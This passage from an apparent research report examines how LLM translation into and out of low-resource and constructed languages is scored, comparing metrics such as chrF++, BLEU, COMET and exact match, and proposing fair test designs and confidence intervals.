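*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) uses grammar books differently, to generate artificial training data. In one Kalamang-to-English configuration with ten samples, BLEU fell by 0.6 points and chrF by 0.1, while chrF++ rose by 0.5, so whether translation appeared to improve depended on the score. But all three scores were so low (BLEU 0.9, chrF 14.0, chrF++ 13.1) that these differences are weak evidence about translation quality. The best configuration reached a chrF++ of 21.5, a gain of 8.8.

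### How much does the score explain?

The table compares prompts that differ mainly in whether they include explanations. A positive number means the explanations helped. The differences were calculated for this report, except those reported by Aycock and colleagues.

| Study and model | Score | Into the language | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aycock and colleagues, Kalamang, Gemini 1.5 Flash | chrF++ | +0.7 | −0.3 |
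| Shaw and colleagues, Kalamang, GPT-4.1 | chrF | +1.5 | – |
| The same outputs | chrF++ | +0.9 | – |
| Shaw and colleagues, Kanuri, GPT-4.1 | chrF++ | −1.3 and −1.1 | – |
| Pei and colleagues, Manchu, GPT-4o | chrF | – | +0.1 |
| Šnajdr and colleagues, Kalamang, trained Qwen3-4B | chrF | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Marmonier and colleagues, ciphers, GPT-4o-mini | Correct answers | +7.7 | +9.6 |

The choice between chrF and chrF++ explains very little of the dispute. On the same GPT-4.1 outputs for Kalamang, chrF++ is 1.3 to 4.2 points lower than chrF, but both rank the four prompts in the same order. That difference is also too small to account for the 15.4-point gap between Google's 59.1 and the 43.7 that Aycock and colleagues obtained with the book, the word list and the benchmark's sentence pairs. Most of the remaining 11 to 14 points must come from the models, the prompts and the test sentences.

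The choice between a lenient score and exact answers matters more. The estimate for the ciphers suggests that an average gain of 7.7 points could shrink to 2 or 3 under chrF++, not far from the largest gains measured for Kalamang. So the benefits for natural languages and ciphers may be closer than they appear, though this does not show that they are the same. Aycock and colleagues also found no benefit from the book's explanations in their two grammar tests, which they scored mainly by the share of correct answers.

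Petty and colleagues present their findings as evidence against Aycock and colleagues, but the two groups asked different questions. Aycock and colleagues asked what explanations add once a model has examples. Petty and colleagues asked whether rules and vocabulary are enough without any examples. For GPT-5 with 837 rules, they usually were. The model scored 91.2 on exact match and 97.0 on BLEU, so the positive result does not depend on the choice of score.

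For a weaker model, the choice of score affects the conclusion. With 57 rules, Gemma-3-12b scored 0 on exact match and 76.5 on chrF++. A researcher could take the first score as proof that the model can't use a grammar, or the second as proof that it can.

Differences between models can also be larger than any effect of explanations. With half of the book, Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.8 points higher than Llama 4 Scout when translating into Kalamang. GPT-5 is newer than the models that Aycock, Marmonier and Pei and their colleagues tested, and it may be better at following rules of any kind. But the synchronous grammars are also far easier to follow than a linguist's prose, because they state every rule of the language in the same notation.

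The language and the test sentences affect the raw scores most. GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 on chrF for Kalamang but at most 32.6 for Kanuri, even on simple sentences from a language course. Chen, He and colleagues warn in *Translation or Recitation* that results for different little-documented languages are hard to compare because they may reflect how researchers assembled each test. The Kalamang test sentences, for instance, are short, so a model has few chances to benefit from rules about complex clauses.

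The choice of score probably explains part of why explanations seem to help so little in natural languages, but little of the variation among the studies that use chrF or chrF++. The relevance of the explanations seems at least as important. Marmonier and colleagues chose sentences that tested particular rules and put the relevant excerpts in the prompt. A model given a 500-page book has to find the rule first, and for many test sentences, the examples may already illustrate every rule it needs.

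### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same model, sentences and word list throughout and compare four prompts: the word list alone, the list with explanations, the list with examples, and the list with both. Without a shared word list, explanations can raise the score just by mentioning useful words, as may have happened with Kalamang.

The researchers would also have to decide what counts as an explanation. Glosses and suffix entries contain grammar, so they should either appear in every prompt or count as part of the explanations. Prompt length should also be controlled, because a model may overlook useful material in a longer text. In the experiment by Aycock and colleagues, the whole book was more than five times as long as its examples. Adding irrelevant text to the shorter prompts would help separate the effect of length from the value of the explanations.

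One version of the test should supply only the relevant passages, and another the whole book. If explanations helped only in the first version, the model would be able to apply rules but not find them in the book. Some test sentences should also require a rule that the examples do not illustrate, as in the enciphered French. Otherwise, a model could succeed by imitating the examples.

The Kalamang test is too small to detect differences of 1 or 2 points. Reducing a standard deviation of 3 points to 0.5 would take about 36 times as many sentences, or 1,800 instead of 50 (own calculation). Comparing the prompts sentence by sentence would take fewer sentences. Kalamang has more than 3,000 translated sentences, but any that appear in the prompt can't be used as test items.

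Running the same four prompts on a natural language and on an enciphered version of it would show how much the scores depend on what the model already knows. Pei and colleagues came close to this with Manchu. Enciphering it lowered GPT-4o's chrF only from 33.7 to 30.9, so most of its performance came from the prompt. But they left the grammar out of the enciphered prompts because it mixes Manchu with English and would have been hard to encipher.

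## Which scores should an evaluation report?

An evaluation should report first the score that comes closest to measuring whether a translation is correct. Which score that is depends on how many correct translations a sentence can have and who or what can recognise them. The other scores help explain the failures.

| Target language | Main result | Supporting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, one valid translation per sentence | Exact match | Bag-of-words match and overlap, chrF++ |
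| Formal, several valid translations | Share of outputs that a parser accepts or that match one of a full set of references | The same scores, against the nearest valid translation |
| Human or constructed | Share of outputs that a proficient reader accepts | chrF++, with its floor and source-copy baseline |

### Formal languages

If each sentence has one valid translation, an evaluation should report exact match as its main score. The grammar provides that translation, so the score needs no judge and no allowance for paraphrase. Exact match doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, but the other scores do. Bag-of-words match identifies outputs whose only fault is word order. When nearly every output contains an error, bag-of-words overlap shows how many of the correct words a model produces. chrF++ gives credit for words that are slightly misspelled. BLEU adds the least because it depends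 heavily on the position of an error and on the smoothing method. It is mainly useful for comparison with older results.

If a sentence has several valid translations, scoring against a single reference penalises correct answers that differ from it. A researcher can list all the translations when there are few. But a sentence with eight verbs that each have three possible forms has 6,561 versions (own calculation), so it is simpler to have a parser check each output against the grammar.

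The researcher still has to decide what counts as valid. Petty and colleagues accepted verb forms that did not agree with the subject. It would be better to report both the share of outputs with acceptable words in the right order and the share that also have correct agreement. The difference between them would measure the feature that the test varies.

A conventional parser can also test the scoring. It follows the grammar without mistakes, so its translations should score 100. When either language marked agreement, GPT-5's average exact match was below 50 at every grammar size. If a parser scored 100 on the same sentences, the model would be at fault, but if the parser also scored below 50, the fault would be in the references or the scoring program.

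### Human and constructed languages

No one can list every correct translation into a human language, so an evaluation should report a reader's judgment first. In the Uralic study by Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, a linguist accepted 13 of 272 translations when the model had no help, 43 when the prompt included analyses and 55 when the model had tools.

The linguist also named the main error in each rejected translation. These labels show progress that the number of accepted translations does not, because with help many outputs were still wrong but much closer to the source. Without help, 183 translations replaced the whole situation or made several major changes to it, compared with 96 with the analyses and 83 with the tools. Translations with a wrong word in an otherwise recognisable sentence rose from 36 without help to 53 with the analyses and 48 with the tools (own totals).

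chrF++ supports the verdicts but can't replace them. For Udmurt, the analyses in the prompt raised chrF++ from 24.5 to 26.2, while the number of accepted translations stayed at four. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen's explanation is that the Udmurt dictionary has no English side, so the prompt contained grammatical information but no English meanings.

Ideally, at least two readers who know the source language would judge the outputs independently. If no proficient reader is available, chrF++ has to be the main score, but it can only be used to compare systems tested on the same sentences, not to measure how many translations are correct.

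### Preparing the outputs for comparison

Before computing any score, the researcher has to extract the translation from the model's answer. Petty and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it did not end in the required format. The rule is clear, but an evaluation should report how often it applied. Otherwise, readers can't tell a model that translates well but doesn't follow the format from one that can't translate.

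In the Uralic study, 40,783 of the 62,920 outputs were already a single clean line and 4,072 were empty. A language model read the other 18,065 and copied out the translation. A program then confirmed that each extracted text occurred word for word in the original output, so the language model could not have accidentally improved a translation. Some models had format problems very often. Hammer2.1-3b, a small model specialised in calling software functions, gave no recoverable translation in 42.4% of its outputs, compared with 4.3% for models without that specialisation.

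The evaluation should then apply the same Unicode normalization to the extracted text and the reference. Exact match on the unnormalized text is also worth keeping, since a large difference between the two results would expose a storage problem like the one that may affect pointed Hebrew.

### Which words go wrong?

A sentence score can hide a model's repeated failures on the same words. Chang and Bafna use an average over the vocabulary that weights every word equally, which can reveal these failures. Suppose a test contains one word 90 times and another 10 times. A model that gets the common word right 90% of the time and always misses the rare one is right in 81% of all cases, but its average over the two words is only 45% (own calculation).

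This method needs many examples of each word. In Petty and colleagues' size test, 240 sentences contain only about 4,200 words (own estimate), while the largest grammar has 8,037 rules, most of them presumably vocabulary entries. A typical word would therefore appear once or not at all. With large grammars, averaging over classes such as names, nouns and verbs makes more sense.

For human languages, the accuracy of per-word scoring depends on the quality of its dictionaries. In one of Chang and Bafna's examples, a model translates an Occitan sentence as "Workers often need to obtain their superiors' approval", while the reference has "must often get". The program gives credit for "obtain" because it counts it as a synonym of "get", but gives none for *devon* ("must"), even though "need to" is a reasonable translation.

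Chang and Bafna also tested words in isolation, which requires no translated sentences, so they could cover more than 2,700 languages. Where they could compare the two, a model's score for single words correlated with its BLEU score for sentences, at 0.87 into English and 0.77 from English. A word test can therefore give a rough idea of translation ability when there are no reference translations, but it does not test grammar.

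Another useful measure is whether a model confuses related words. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in 122 languages with little training data. One system translated a Meiteilon sentence meaning "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger" as "I believe a snake is stronger than a crocodile." Both animals are wrong, but the translation scores 63.0 on chrF++ (own calculation).

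Their measure uses lists of animals, colours, weekdays, months and numbers. If words from these lists occur *N* times in the references, and the outputs contain the right word *R* times and a different word from the same list *W* times, then

correct = 100 × *R*/*N*, confusion = 100 × *W*/*N*, unknown = 100 × (*N* − *R* − *W*)/*N*

Nielsen and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro use a 4,000-entry dictionary to correct the output of a specialised translation system. The table shows results for translation into English for the 20% of languages with the most confusion.

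| System | Correct | Confusion | Unknown | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system alone | 49.6 | 8.3 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| With Gemini's corrections | 57.0 | 4.8 | 38.2 | 46.3 |

Confusion fell by more than 40% (own calculation), while chrF rose only one point. A reader who saw only chrF would probably think the corrections had done very little.

The measure can also go wrong. When Gemini translated by itself, it got only 2.9% of the listed words right across all 122 languages, and 93.0% were unknown, yet its chrF was 48.5. Translations that overlap this much with the reference should contain many more of the right numbers and weekdays, so the extraction or scoring may contain an error (own inference).

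Nielsen and colleagues calculated confusion only for translation into English, because a simple search can miss a correct word whose ending has changed. The Udmurt word for "April", for example, is *oshtolez'* in the dictionary but *oshtoleze* in "in April 2020". A synchronous grammar avoids this problem because it lists every word form with its class, so a program can count how often a model replaces a name with another name, or a verb with another verb.

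### Outputs that are not translations

A low average may mean that a model translates badly, or that many of its outputs are not translations at all. An evaluation should therefore count the outputs that copy the source, use the wrong language, repeat themselves or are empty. The table adds four conditions to the percentages given earlier, which Chelombitko and Hämäläinen calculated for all their models together:

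| Direction and help | None of these problems | Copied source | Other source-language text | Looping or far too long | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, none | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Into English, tools | 90.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Into Uralic, analyses | 67.1 | 5.9 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 0.8 |
| Into Uralic, tool instructions but no tools | 50.1 | 7.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

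The last row helps to explain a result from the earlier discussion of floors, which the average chrF++ scores could not do. For translation into the Uralic languages, the share of outputs without these problems fell from 72.0% to 42.5% when the models had tools. Adding only the instructions for using tools lowered it to 50.1%, so about three quarters of the drop may come from the longer instructions and not from the tools (own calculation).

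These counts describe only the form of an output, so an evaluation should report them alongside a measure of correctness. For an invented language, a program can also report what share of an output's words come from the target vocabulary, the source vocabulary, English or none of these. Petty and colleagues' error categories already use most of this information.

### Can a trained metric replace overlap?

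Unlike BLEU and chrF++, a trained metric such as COMET can detect when two different wordings have the same meaning. But it requires a model of the target language, so it can't be used for a language invented for the test. Jeong and colleagues know of no suitable model for the constructed languages in their collection either.

COMET would still return a score for such a language, but it could be misleading. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes a test in which researchers replaced a system's translations with empty lines. The empty outputs scored well below the real translations but above zero, and their scores varied with the source sentence. The paper recommends setting the score of every empty output to zero before averaging.

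In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested how metrics respond to copied source text and to the wrong language. They left the translations unchanged and damaged the references, either by inserting pieces of the source or by replacing the whole reference with a translation into a third language. The table shows how often each metric's score was higher with the damaged reference than with the original.

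| Metric | Source text in the reference | Reference in a third language |
|---|---|---|
| chrF or chrF++ | 1% | 0% |
| XCOMET-XXL (trained) | 1% | 12% |
| MetricX-24-XXL (trained) | 1% | 14% |

The trained metrics detected copied source text as reliably as character overlap did, but they penalized a third language less. XCOMET's penalty was especially small when the reference was short. For English to German, its average score with a reference in the wrong language was 83 for the shortest passages and 24 for the longest. When ranking nine translation systems, the wrong-language references also reversed the order of 3 or 4 of the 36 pairs under the trained metrics, compared with at most one under the overlap scores.

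The experiment paired genuine translations with damaged references, so it does not show that trained metrics reward outputs in the wrong language. For a metric that also takes the source as input, ignoring a useless reference might be correct. Scoring copied sources and wrong-language outputs against good references would test the risk directly.

Another result from Kim and colleagues needs checking. When they swapped names in the references, the overlap score rose by 43.3 points on average. Swapping names can't normally make a reference so much more similar to an unchanged translation, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways too (own inference).

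### Can the model translate its answer back?

In round-trip translation, a model translates an English sentence into the new language and back into English, and the researcher compares the result with the original. This appears to avoid the need for a judge or a metric in the new language.

Jeong and colleagues used this method to check whether chrF++ reflects meaning. They scored the returned English with chrF++ and with BERTScore, which compares a neural network's representations of the words. The correlation between the two scores was 0.82 for the original Qwen3.5-9B across 21 constructed languages, and 0.83 for the versions they trained on eight of them. Because both scores compare English with English, the correlation shows that chrF++ tracks meaning in English but is only weak evidence that it does so in Klingon or Toki Pona.

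A model can also score 100 on the round-trip test without using the new language, by copying the English sentence at both steps. Jeong and colleagues recognise that the original model may sometimes copy, so they also report the result for the trained versions.

Answering in another familiar language works nearly as well as copying. Asked to translate "This country is small" into Interlingua, the smallest Gemma 4 model in their test wrote "Questo país è piccolo", which is Italian apart from one word. Most language models could probably translate this back into the original English easily. But it scores 11.7 on chrF++ against the correct Interlingua, "Iste pais es parve", about the same as unrelated text would (own calculation).

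A round trip is therefore useful only after a separate check that the intermediate text is in the right language. Having a different model translate back would make a private code between the two steps less likely, but it would not catch an intermediate text written in Italian. If a synchronous grammar defines the language, a parser can do the return translation, and it would reject English or Italian because their words are not in the grammar.

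### How certain are the scores?

A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of sentences it is based on. The tables in Petty and colleagues' paper suggest 240 sentences for each model and grammar size. The smallest bag-of-words match above zero in the size test is 0.4%. If this represents one output, the sample contains between 223 and 285 sentences. GPT-5's exact match scores include 75.0%, 96.7% and 97.9%. Within that range, only a sample of 240 can produce all three scores after rounding, with 180, 232 and 235 correct outputs (own calculation). The sample could also be a multiple of 240 if 0.4% represents more than one output.

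A score of 0 out of 240 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. With 3,000 sentences and no successes, that limit would be 0.1%. GPT-5 got 117 of 240 outputs right with 8,037 rules, or 48.7%, and the usual two-sided 95% interval for that rate runs from 42.5% to 55.0% (own calculations, using Wilson's method).

These intervals account only for the choice of sentences. GPT-5's exact match scores differed by 27.5 points between two tests with the same word orders and nearly the same grammar size, far more than chance should produce with 240 sentences. An evaluation should therefore use several grammars for each condition and report how much the results vary between them.

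BLEU and chrF++ are not simple counts, so their intervals need a different method, the bootstrap. It draws sentences at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the score. This is repeated, typically 1,000 times or more, and the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. To compare two systems, the researcher uses the same sentences for both in every draw. Using this method, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen found that, excluding Udmurt, the analyses significantly improved chrF++ for translation into English in 25 of 30 combinations of model and language.

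Comparing two counts also requires the results for each sentence. With tools, the linguist accepted 12 more translations than with the analyses in the prompt. If the tools gained 12 acceptances and lost none, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. If they gained 30 and lost 18, it would occur by chance about 11% of the time (own calculations). Both calculations still treat the 272 translations as independent, although they come from the same 68 sentences in four languages.

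### An example of a complete report

The Uralic study includes nearly all the details needed to report one result in full. Qwen3.8-27B translated 68 sentences of literary prose from Komi-Zyrian into English, first without help and then with tools for looking up and analysing words. Each token it generated was the most probable one. One expert linguist compared each output with a single English reference and accepted it if it conveyed the same content.

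| Result | No help | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted translations | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 23 of 68 (33.8%) |
| 95% interval for acceptance | 6% to 22% | 24% to 46% |
| Rejected: situation replaced or several major changes | 39 | 9 |
| Rejected: wrong meaning of a word or phrase | 10 | 15 |
| Rejected: wrong participant | 3 | 9 |
| Rejected: other errors | 8 | 12 |
| chrF++ | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| BLEU | 10.2 | 19.6 |
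| chrF++ floor, from unrelated English sentences | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| chrF++ source-copy baseline | about 4 | about 4 |

We calculated the intervals ourselves and estimated the source-copy baseline from eight sentences printed in the article. The baseline is low because the two languages use different alphabets.

The tools clearly helped. Even if all eight translations that the linguist accepted without tools had become unacceptable with them, chance would produce an improvement this large only about 1% of the time (own calculation). But about two thirds of the translations made with tools were still unacceptable.

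The article gives the SacreBLEU settings for BLEU as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp`, meaning one reference, case-sensitive scoring, no effective order, the standard tokenizer and exponential smoothing. A complete report would add the program's version number and a separate settings line for chrF++, showing that it uses sequences of up to six characters and sequences of up to two words. It would also give the number of copied, wrong-language, looping and empty outputs for this model alone.
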